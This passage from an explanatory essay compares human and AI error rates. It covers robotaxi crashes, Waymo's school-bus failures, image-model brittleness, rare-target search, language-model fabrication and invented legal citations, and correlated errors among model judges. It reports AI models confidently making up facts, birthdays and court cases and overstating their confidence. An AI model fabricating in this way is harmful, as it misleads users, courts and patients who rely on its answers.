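Jang mainly examined whether automated cars and people have different kinds of crash. That comparison doesn't require mileage, so it can include every operator, though most of the driverless crashes were still Waymo's. Crashes in which a car turned across another's path made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, depending on the definitions. For single-vehicle crashes, the figure was 0.19 to 0.56. These ratios compare shares, so the fall in crashes per mile is larger. If total crashes per mile are 68% lower, halving a crash type's share reduces its rate by 84%, close to the 85% that IIHS reports for single-vehicle crashes.

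The difference is clearest in rear-end crashes. When one human driver rear-ends another, one car strikes and one is struck, so the ratio of striking to struck cars is 1. Jang's ratio for automated cars was 0.12, meaning they hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times they were hit from behind.

Teoh and colleagues have evidence against another possible explanation for a low ratio, that automated cars brake abruptly and so get hit more often. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often. These rates are 9% and 60% of the human rates, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.15, close to Jang's figure.

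Jang's paper is a single-author preprint. Claude's label for the type of crash matched the companies' structured data only 74% of the time. Claude also tended to adopt the companies' account of events. In 26 crashes the damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, and Claude identified only seven of them. Jang therefore used the damage data for the rear-end result.

### Deaths

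Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US human rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need roughly 215 to 270 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. One death would raise that to between 340 and 430 million. A fleet that was really half as deadly as human drivers would need about a billion miles if its record matched its true rate exactly.

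Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo had covered more than 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers. Waymo's researchers pool deaths with serious injuries because there are too few deaths to analyse alone. The pooled result is strong evidence about severe crashes as a group, and it would be surprising if Waymo's death rate were higher than human drivers'. But the pooled result can't rule out a rare kind of fatal crash that people would avoid.

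The human death rate also isn't a like-for-like baseline, since it covers motorways and country roads as well as city streets. It also changes over time, and rose from 1.11 to 1.37 during the pandemic, partly because some people drove more dangerously on emptier roads. Waymo updates its software, so miles from 2022 are weaker evidence about the cars it runs today. Quartz also reports analysts' warning that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has already mapped. The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for conditions like those in the test.

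### Criticism of the crash comparison

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts that Waymo crashes less than people do, but argues that human drivers are a poor standard because US drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. This is a good argument for building more railways, but a weaker criticism of a study that set out to compare two kinds of driver. Still, the public may well demand more of self-driving cars than of people.

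Waymo's taxis spend nearly 15% more time driving around empty than Uber and Lyft cars do, and a crash rate per mile doesn't account for the risk from those extra miles. The effect is probably modest, since Teoh's figures imply that if Waymo drove 15% more miles for each trip, its crash rate per trip would still be about 63% lower than that of human drivers.

Streetsblog's strongest objection is that the study counts only collisions. A car that blocks an ambulance or passes a stopped school bus may cause or nearly cause serious harm without hitting anything. Crash rates leave out such events, no matter how many miles the cars drive.

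IIHS president David Harkey said the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues also say their method of reading each description by hand is unsustainable as the number of incidents grows.

### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In 2025, Waymo cars in Georgia and Texas passed such buses. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo found a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for the bus and then drive on.

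The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, notes that the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17, 2025. Waymo installed a software update on November 17, and on December 10 it told NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for that update. Waymo said that its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations.

The problem continued on January 12, 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. According to Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, the NTSB found that the car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

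The software had handled the hard part by stopping and asking for help, and a person then gave the wrong answer. A passenger or a parent cares about the error rate of the whole system, including its remote staff. That rate differs from the software's own, just as a doctor's error rate after a pharmacist's check differs from the raw rate, except that here the check introduced the error.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to the Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason: "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date." The safety researcher Philip Koopman had written early that year, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*,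 that the recall had not fully fixed the problem.

Waymo's replies are partly convincing. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer said that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. In November, Waymo added that it had received no citations since March. But a citation requires someone to notice and record the offence, and the period included the summer holidays.

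It is unclear whether Waymo's cars are worse than people around school buses. The Austin school district recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six, but the published counts don't include how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered. Comparing error rates would require that number and the same figure for human drivers on the same routes. People break this rule too, as the five other vehicles did on January 12, but nobody counted the drivers who waited.

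It is also hard to check that a fix has worked. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with stopped buses, all without a failure, to establish that its cars fail at fewer than 1 in 1,000. The cars could drive tens of millions of ordinary miles and meet far fewer stopped buses than that. Tests in simulation, or with a real bus on a closed road, would provide the encounters more quickly, but they would need to vary as much as real streets do.

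### Distorted images

Researchers can produce as many unusual inputs as they want. In the image study that provided the human–model kappa ratio described earlier, Xu and colleagues used pictures from 16 categories that other researchers had already distorted, for example by blurring them, adding noise or lowering the contrast. Blur and noise have no common unit of strength, so Xu and colleagues used human accuracy to put all the distortions on one scale.

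They first converted each accuracy *a* into its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. The score for a distortion is then

(mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on clear images) / standard deviation on clear images.

People's mean logit on clear images was 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If a blur cuts their accuracy to 70%, the logit is 0.85 and the score is (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −4.6. Noise that cuts accuracy to 70% gets the same score, even if the pictures look very different.

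The scores fell into four groups, from images about as easy as clear ones to images where people did no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues excluded the last group from the comparison with models. They then tested 31 models of three types. Convolutional networks build up a picture from small patches, vision transformers relate distant parts of a picture to one another, and vision-language models also learn from text that accompanies images.

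On the easiest images, the models were usually more accurate than people. On moderately distorted images, people tended to make mistakes on the same images as one another, and the models' mistakes overlapped less with theirs. Convolutional networks made errors more like people's than vision transformers did, even though the transformers were typically more accurate on clear images.

Under heavier distortion, convolutional networks' errors on blurred or noisy images overlapped with people's barely more than expected by chance, and people were often more accurate than the models on blurred images. Vision transformers' errors resembled people's more than convolutional networks' did, unlike under lighter distortion. Vision-language models ranked high in similarity to people at both levels, but no model's errors matched people's as closely as people's matched one another's.

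People's accuracy also varied less from one distortion to another than the models' did. A model might do better than people on one kind of distortion and much worse on another that people found equally hard. Testing on clear or slightly distorted images would have revealed little of this.

The study has only four participants for each distortion setting, and its models are old by 2026 standards, so current models may be much less brittle. The scale ranks images by how hard they are for people, which makes it good for comparing people and models on images of equal human difficulty. But it isn't designed to find the inputs that cause the most trouble in practice, which are easy for people and hard for a model, such as a school bus with its stop arm out.

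### Rare targets and human searchers

People also have trouble with rare events, but for a different reason. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for a tool among other objects in a cluttered picture. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one in ten pictures contained a tool and 30% when one in a hundred did, though the tools were no harder to see.

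Wolfe and colleagues (2007) repeated the experiment in several forms in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. They concluded that people who rarely find a target can still tell targets from clutter just as well, but want stronger evidence before they say yes. This is usually sensible because it reduces false alarms, but it is dangerous when the rare target is a bomb or a tumour.

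Some of the misses may come from haste. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, and the effect of rarity largely disappeared. Their participants had often pressed "no" out of habit and noticed a moment later, which Reason would call a slip. But Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that in harder searches, such as checking X-rays of luggage, people missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

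The effect also appears among experts. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Cancer is rare in screening, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, half of them with cancer, they missed 12%. The test session differed from the clinic in other ways, and 50 cancers is a small sample, but the difference is in the same direction as in the laboratory results.

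People miss rare things that they would recognise easily if those things came up more often. Brittle models fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, even if the inputs come up every day. An image classifier that handles each scan separately also gives the same answer whether the previous thousand scans were healthy or not. (A language model that reads many cases in one conversation may not, since the earlier cases are part of its input.)

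The remedies for people and classifiers therefore differ. Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay alert afterwards. This would not help a fixed classifier, which needs training examples of the unusual cases or a rule for passing them to a person.

Ordinary tests therefore understate human and AI error rates for different reasons. Suppose radiologists miss 12% of cancers and a program misses 20% in a test where half the scans show cancer. In the clinic, where cancer is much rarer, the radiologists might miss 30%, as in the study by Evans and colleagues, while the program would still miss 20% if the scans were similar. But if the clinic bought a new scanner whose images were unlike any in the program's training data, the program's miss rate could jump while the radiologists' barely changed.

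Checking the work of an AI that seldom errs is also a search for rare targets. IIHS makes a similar point about cars that steer themselves but need a driver to watch the road, where monotony wears down attention and many drivers trust the system too much. If the miss rates from the 2005 experiment applied to someone checking 10,000 documents, an AI with a 10% error rate would make 1,000 errors, and the checker would miss 160. An AI with a 1% error rate would make 100 errors, and the checker would miss 30. The AI's error rate would be ten times lower, but the number of missed errors would fall only about fivefold.

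## Confident fabrication

Checking is hardest when a wrong answer looks just like a right one. Language models often produce such answers by fabrication, presenting a made-up statement as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

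### Facts with no pattern

In pretraining, a language model learns from a huge body of text which sentences are likely. Developers then adjust the model in post-training to make it more useful, partly by rewarding good answers. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that pretraining produces false statements and that post-training fails to remove them.

Kalai and colleagues compare producing statements with judging them. A model that gives every sentence a probability can also judge sentences, by accepting those above some threshold and rejecting the rest. If it judges badly, it must give some false sentences too much probability, so it will sometimes produce them. They prove that a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate as a judge, when half the sentences it judges are true and half are random errors. A model that misjudges 10% of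 sentences would therefore produce falsehoods at least about 20% of the time. Two corrections lower this bound, but they are small if there are many more wrong answers than right ones and the model is well calibrated, as pretrained models usually are.

A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will face a fact it has never seen by using a result from Alan Turing, that the share of observations in a sample that appear exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be new. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are the only one for that person. About 20% of the birthdays that come up later will then be new to the model, and a guess is right about once in 365 times. The pretrained model should therefore get at least about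 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every birthday in its training text was correct. It will rarely get Einstein's wrong, because his appears so often.

The proof covers only models that imitate their training text well. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid all these errors, but it would imitate that text very poorly. Kalai and colleagues accept that a program that answers from a fixed list and declines everything else would be easy to build and would never fabricate.

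Some errors have a different cause. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, although there is one. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably. Better reasoning fixes this kind of error, but it can't supply a birthday that the model has never seen.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right on each of 100 hard questions. If it guesses, it earns about 10 marks and makes about 90 false statements. If it admits that it doesn't know, it earns nothing, so a developer who chooses between models by score will choose the one that guesses.

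Their remedy is to deduct marks for wrong answers and to print the rule in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where *t* is the confidence the test demands. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is above zero when c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c > t. A model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should decline. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

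Examiners have penalized people's wrong answers for decades, for example in Indian entrance exams and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the main AI benchmarks to do the same, since developers care less about separate tests of fabrication. They also want each question to state how confident a model should be before answering, because the right amount of caution depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

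The mathematical argument about pretraining is solid, given its assumptions, but the claim about benchmarks is more speculative. A survey of scoring rules can't show how much those rules affect training, and a company can reward "I don't know" in its own training however public benchmarks score it. Still, the claim fits the finding by Zhou and colleagues that models tuned to follow instructions declined far fewer questions and gave more wrong answers.

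### Fabrication rates in 2026

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test on difficult factual questions written by people. The model had no web search or other tools. It got 60.1% of the questions right and said it was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right. Those wrong answers give three different rates, depending on the denominator:

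| Wrong answers as a share of | Rate for Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- |
| All questions | 27% |
| Questions it answered | 31% |
| Questions it failed to get right | 68% |

The testing company Artificial Analysis uses the last of these denominators for its hallucination rate. In April 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57% of its factual questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%. That implies that the model answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly and declined to answer about 6%. The Decoder reports a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5, which tends to answer even when it is uncertain. This rate doesn't mean that the model makes up half its answers. According to the newsletter writer karozieminski, Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, 17%, because it declined more often.

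Anthropic's main score in these tests is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is Kalai's rule with a threshold of 0.5. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 when it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, so the extra answers must have been right about half the time. If a wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, one extra right answer and one extra wrong answer would together lower the score by 2 points. A pharmacist, for whom wrong answers are more harmful, should prefer Mythos 5, though someone settling a bet might prefer Mythos 5.1.

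Models with a search tool can look facts up, so these tests probably overstate how often they fabricate in ordinary use. But search doesn't solve the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. Those tools are older than the models above, and the article counted an answer as a hallucination if it cited a real source for something the source didn't support.

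### The same questions for people and models

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked people and chatbots the same questions and how confident they were. In one study, 110 people answered 22 trivia questions, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. Each question had two options, so guessing would get 11 right on average. Participants earned a cent for each right answer and ten cents for accurately estimating their score. The researchers asked each model the same questions 100 times.

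| | Right answers | Predicted score | Estimated score afterwards | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 0.50 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 0.48 |

A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance. People's confidence in individual answers did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, while the confidence of three of the models helped slightly. ChatGPT and Gemini greatly overestimated their scores, and Sonnet underestimated its own.

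People were better at judging their own scores in a drawing game with 20 sketches to identify. They expected to get 13.1 right, got 12.4, and afterwards estimated 12.9. ChatGPT-4 got 12.5 right and raised its estimate from 13.2 to 16.1. Gemini identified fewer than one sketch on average and afterwards estimated 14.4. Carnegie Mellon University's article on the research, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, reports that only the people could adjust their expectations. That is true of the drawing game, but in the trivia people's estimates of their own scores were off by an average of 3.5 questions beforehand and 3.7 afterwards, while both Claude models became more accurate.

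People were overconfident in some of the other studies. They expected to predict 4.3 of nine Oscar winners and got 3.7, and they expected to get 18 of 30 questions about university life right and got 15.5. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa found a much larger gap in an older experiment. They asked students for ranges the students were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions, and 43% of the answers fell outside those ranges.

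The chatbots in these studies date from 2023 to early 2025. Testing one model 100 times provides less evidence than testing 100 people, because every run draws on the same knowledge. The human participants were online volunteers who were paid very little, not professionals answering questions in their own field.

Newer models may still lack a sense of what they in particular know. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, collected yes-or-no confidence judgements from 20 leading models on six benchmarks. Once they removed the questions on which all the models agreed, a model's greater confidence no longer went with better performance, probably because models have learned which questions are generally hard. Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because reasoning models tried to solve the problem before saying whether they could.

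### False memories and wrong references

People also produce fluent, plausible falsehoods without meaning to. In *Creating False Memories* (1995), Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read people lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake". Participants later recalled an obvious related word that was not on the list, in this case "sleep", for 40% of the lists in one experiment and 55% in another. A language model makes a similar error when it fills in a plausible but false birthday.

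Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell (1995) went further and tried to persuade 24 people that they had once been lost in a shopping mall as children. Seven came to remember the invented event at least in part. But they described it in about 50 words on average, compared with 138 for real events, which would have given a careful listener a clue that something was wrong.

Errors in written references are a closer comparison with AI fabrication. In a 2025 review of 46 studies, Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas found that when medical papers attributed a claim to a source, they misreported the source 16.9% of the time. About half of these errors were serious, and accuracy had not improved over time. Human authors also cite works that don't exist, though usually by accident. The management researcher Anne-Wil Harzing found nearly 400 papers citing an article called "The art of writing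 a scientific article", which existed only as an example in a publisher's template. Most were conference papers whose authors had probably forgotten to delete the example, which Reason would call a lapse.

### Invented cases in court

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for copies, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had written too. Judge Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" and fined them and their firm $5,000.

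Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It contained 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools, and says there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

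The fall may be smaller than it looks. The four counts for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years, but the database had only 712 near the end of 2025. If the quarterly counts go by the date of the decision, Charlotin found more than 200 of those older decisions after that, and he will probably find more from recent months too.

The total also doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI or how many fake citations went unnoticed. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026, including 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. People representing themselves often have no access to a legal database or a colleague who could check their work. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that journalists found at least 25 cases with AI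 problems in England and Wales in 2026. In one, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

Courts and opponents find these citations mostly by looking them up. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) recounts that the plaintiff in *Mercante v. Tarzia* noticed odd citations in the other side's filings. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in a Delaware case, the court itself found the false authorities. Some filers left more obvious clues. One brief still contained the line "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text", according to the court's report, quoted in National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You’re Out*.

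Judges have generally blamed lawyers for failing to check citations rather than for using AI. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), Judge Katherine Failla wrote that the court "does not oppose the use of AI to assist in legal research and writing". The lawyer kept filing false citations after she warned him, so she entered judgment against his client and later awarded about $39,000 in fees and costs. In *Mercante*, the judge found that a lawyer who cited one invented case had broken the same rule as the lawyer in *Flycatcher*, but imposed no penalty.

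Judges' staff have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal court order that a law clerk drafted with an AI tool. The order cited a non-existent appeal decision and quoted invented people. In October 2026 an appeals court took the case away from the judge.

Fabrication is especially likely to be discovered in court, because the other side has a strong incentive to check every citation. Most readers of a business report or a health leaflet have neither the incentive nor the tools to check the claims.

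### Misquoted cases and invented ones

Nobody appears to have measured how often lawyers misquoted or misdescribed cases before chatbots, so the medical figure is the nearest baseline. It counts real sources that authors misreported, while most of the alarm over AI is about sources that don't exist. Comparing people with AI therefore depends on whether misreporting a real source and inventing one count as the same error.

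An invented citation and a real one that doesn't support the claim do the same damage to an argument, since both leave the claim without the support it appears to have. But the invented one is much easier to catch. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that a free tool can check whether a cited case exists by matching it against more than 18 million citations. Finding out whether a real case supports the point takes a careful read.

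Suppose a lawyer and a program each write a brief with 100 citations. The lawyer misdescribes eight cases, while the program misdescribes four and invents six. If both kinds of error count equally, the program is slightly worse, with ten errors to eight. But a clerk could spend half an hour checking that every cited case exists and remove the six invented ones, leaving the program with four errors and the lawyer with eight. Without that check, the program's brief is worse, and its invented cases also waste the time of everyone who tries to find them.

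It makes sense to count fabricated and misrepresented cases separately, as Charlotin does in *AI Hallucination Cases*. His entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. A single total would hide a shift from one kind of error to the other, which may already be under way. Hicks cites a recent test in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that would pass a citation check but relied on decisions a court had set aside, or conceded points their client didn't need to give up.

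Correcting a misquotation also takes more work than deleting an invented case. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500.

### Missing signs of doubt

A common argument is that fabrication is worse than human error, even when both are equally frequent, because it lacks the signs of doubt that readers rely on. Daniel Oppenheimer, a researcher on the trivia study, told Bittel that people notice when a speaker furrows their brow or is slow to answer, and that AI gives fewer such cues.

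A model's stated confidence often does little to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a 2025 test on questions from China's nursing exam, found that GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher on 165 of its 166 right answers and on 67 of its 71 wrong ones. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that older models stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong, but that the probabilities they calculated internally, which users normally don't see, were higher for right answers.

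The argument works best for conversation. Readers can't see hesitation in a medical paper that misreports a source, or tell which citations in a legal brief its author was unsure about. Even in conversation, people's confidence can be uninformative, as it was in the trivia study. People also bluff. Kalai and colleagues point out that students do it in written exams, and the lawyers in *Mata* defended their fake cases when the court challenged them.

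The detail in fabrications is a better reason to think they are worse. A person who gives a case name, a volume and a page number has nearly always looked them up, because inventing them takes effort and is plainly dishonest. The false memories of the shopping mall contained little detail. A model can produce an invented reference as easily as a real one, so detail no longer shows that anyone has consulted a source. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) found that the length of an AI's explanation affects how much people trust it, which suggests that many readers still treat detail as evidence.

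At the same frequency, fabrication is worse for readers who can't check an answer and who judge it by how specific it is, such as a patient asking a chatbot about a drug. It is less of a problem when someone can quickly look up the answer and does so.

Developers can also train models to decline. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" when they were uncertain. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. Instructions can help too. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), a small test on older models, telling GPT-4o when to abstain eliminated its fabrications but also made it decline 10% of the questions it could have answered.

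If Moran and Whiting are right, such training will work better on questions that every model finds hard than on gaps in one model's knowledge. It also has a commercial cost, since users may prefer a model that answers. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both answer more readily when unsure, so their fabrication rates partly reflect how their developer weighed wrong answers against unanswered questions.

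## Errors shared by copies

When a developer makes a model more likely to guess, every copy changes on the same day. Human staff rarely all change at once, and an error rate doesn't show this difference.

Suppose a thousand offices each have a 2% chance of misreading a form on any given day. If they fail independently, about 20 offices misread the form each day, give or take 4. If they all run the same model and fail together, all 1,000 misread it on about one day in 50, and none do on the other days. The average is 20 failures a day either way.

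Independent and simultaneous failures can cost very different amounts, even at the same average error rate. Suppose a central team can correct 40 forms a day, and a misread form costs £10 if corrected the same day and £100 otherwise. With independent failures, the team nearly always keeps up, and the errors cost about £200 a day. If all 1,000 offices instead fail together on one day in 50, the team corrects 40 forms that day and leaves 960 late. This costs £96,400, an average of £1,928 a day over the 50 days. If every error cost £10 regardless of delay, the two patterns would cost the same.

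Most real cases fall between these extremes. If *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two offices, *n* the number of offices and *p* the chance of failure, the standard deviation of the daily count is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r)).

This gives the 4 above when *r* = 0. When *r* = 0.05, a value too small to notice by comparing two offices, it gives about 32, so the team would often have more than 40 forms to correct.

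### The effective number of judges

Shared errors also weaken second opinions. If several judges estimate the same quantity and their errors are independent, averaging *n* estimates divides the variance of the error by *n*. If every pair of judges has errors that correlate at *r*, averaging divides it only by

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Three judges whose errors correlate at *r* = 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges, and three at *r* = 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. Adding judges helps less and less, because this effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 1.3 at *r* = 0.77.

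The formula assumes that the judges are equally accurate and equally correlated, and it describes averages, so it is only a rough guide to votes. But researchers often apply it to panels of language models that grade other models' answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten such judges each picked which of two answers was better in 1,133 pairs. Their errors correlated at 0.206 on average, which makes the ten equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. A unanimous verdict is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears. The shared errors persisted when the researchers varied the models' families, prompts or training seeds.

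*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a stronger correlation, 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. In about half of these unanimous errors, the judges saw a contradiction where the correct label was something else.

### Models from different companies

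A company might hope to avoid shared errors by buying models from several developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are. They compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another set of 14,042. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both had got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. (Kappa would count any two wrong answers as agreement.)

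In the smaller group of models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so picking among them at random would have produced a match a third of the time. In the larger group, where most questions had ten options, models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture or a similar size, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even after the researchers allowed for these factors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

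Random picking is a weak baseline, though. Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, and students who sit the same exam would also tend to fall for the same ones. Mistakes in the answer key could add to the effect. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as sharing an error, and this would happen most often to accurate models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' shared error by only about 5%, so the key was not the main cause there.

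Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Twenty firms each had the same vacancy and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got no interview.

Not all of that 20% is error. Careful recruiters reading the same CV for the same job ought to largely agree, and if they agreed perfectly, 75% of applicants would get no interview. Two of the researchers, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, argued in earlier work that applicants can benefit on average when firms use the same system, because about as many people get jobs and those with offers have more to choose from. Good applicants whom the shared system misjudges are worse off, because they can't find a firm that assesses them differently.

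### Three forecasters in agreement

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model estimated the probability of "yes", and its error was this estimate minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs, with a mean of 0.77. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" on average. The events had already happened, so the models' training data might have included some of the outcomes, but the correlation was almost the same without the questions where this seemed likely.

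Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation for people at 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1.

The human figure may not be comparable, because part of every forecasting error comes from the event itself. Suppose each event is a fair coin toss, and two people independently give probabilities that vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each person's variation adds 0.01, so their errors correlate at 0.25/0.26, or 0.96, even though they made no mistake in common. Researchers would need to measure individual human forecasters on the same questions, with the same definition of error, to show that people are more independent.

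Some of the models' shared error was avoidable, however. The combined forecast of Metaculus users had a Brier score of 0.084, about half that of the best model. The cause of the correlation hardly matters to someone deciding whether to consult three of these models, because averaging three reduces the variance of the error by only about 15% compared with using one.

### Fifteen models vote on Colombian law

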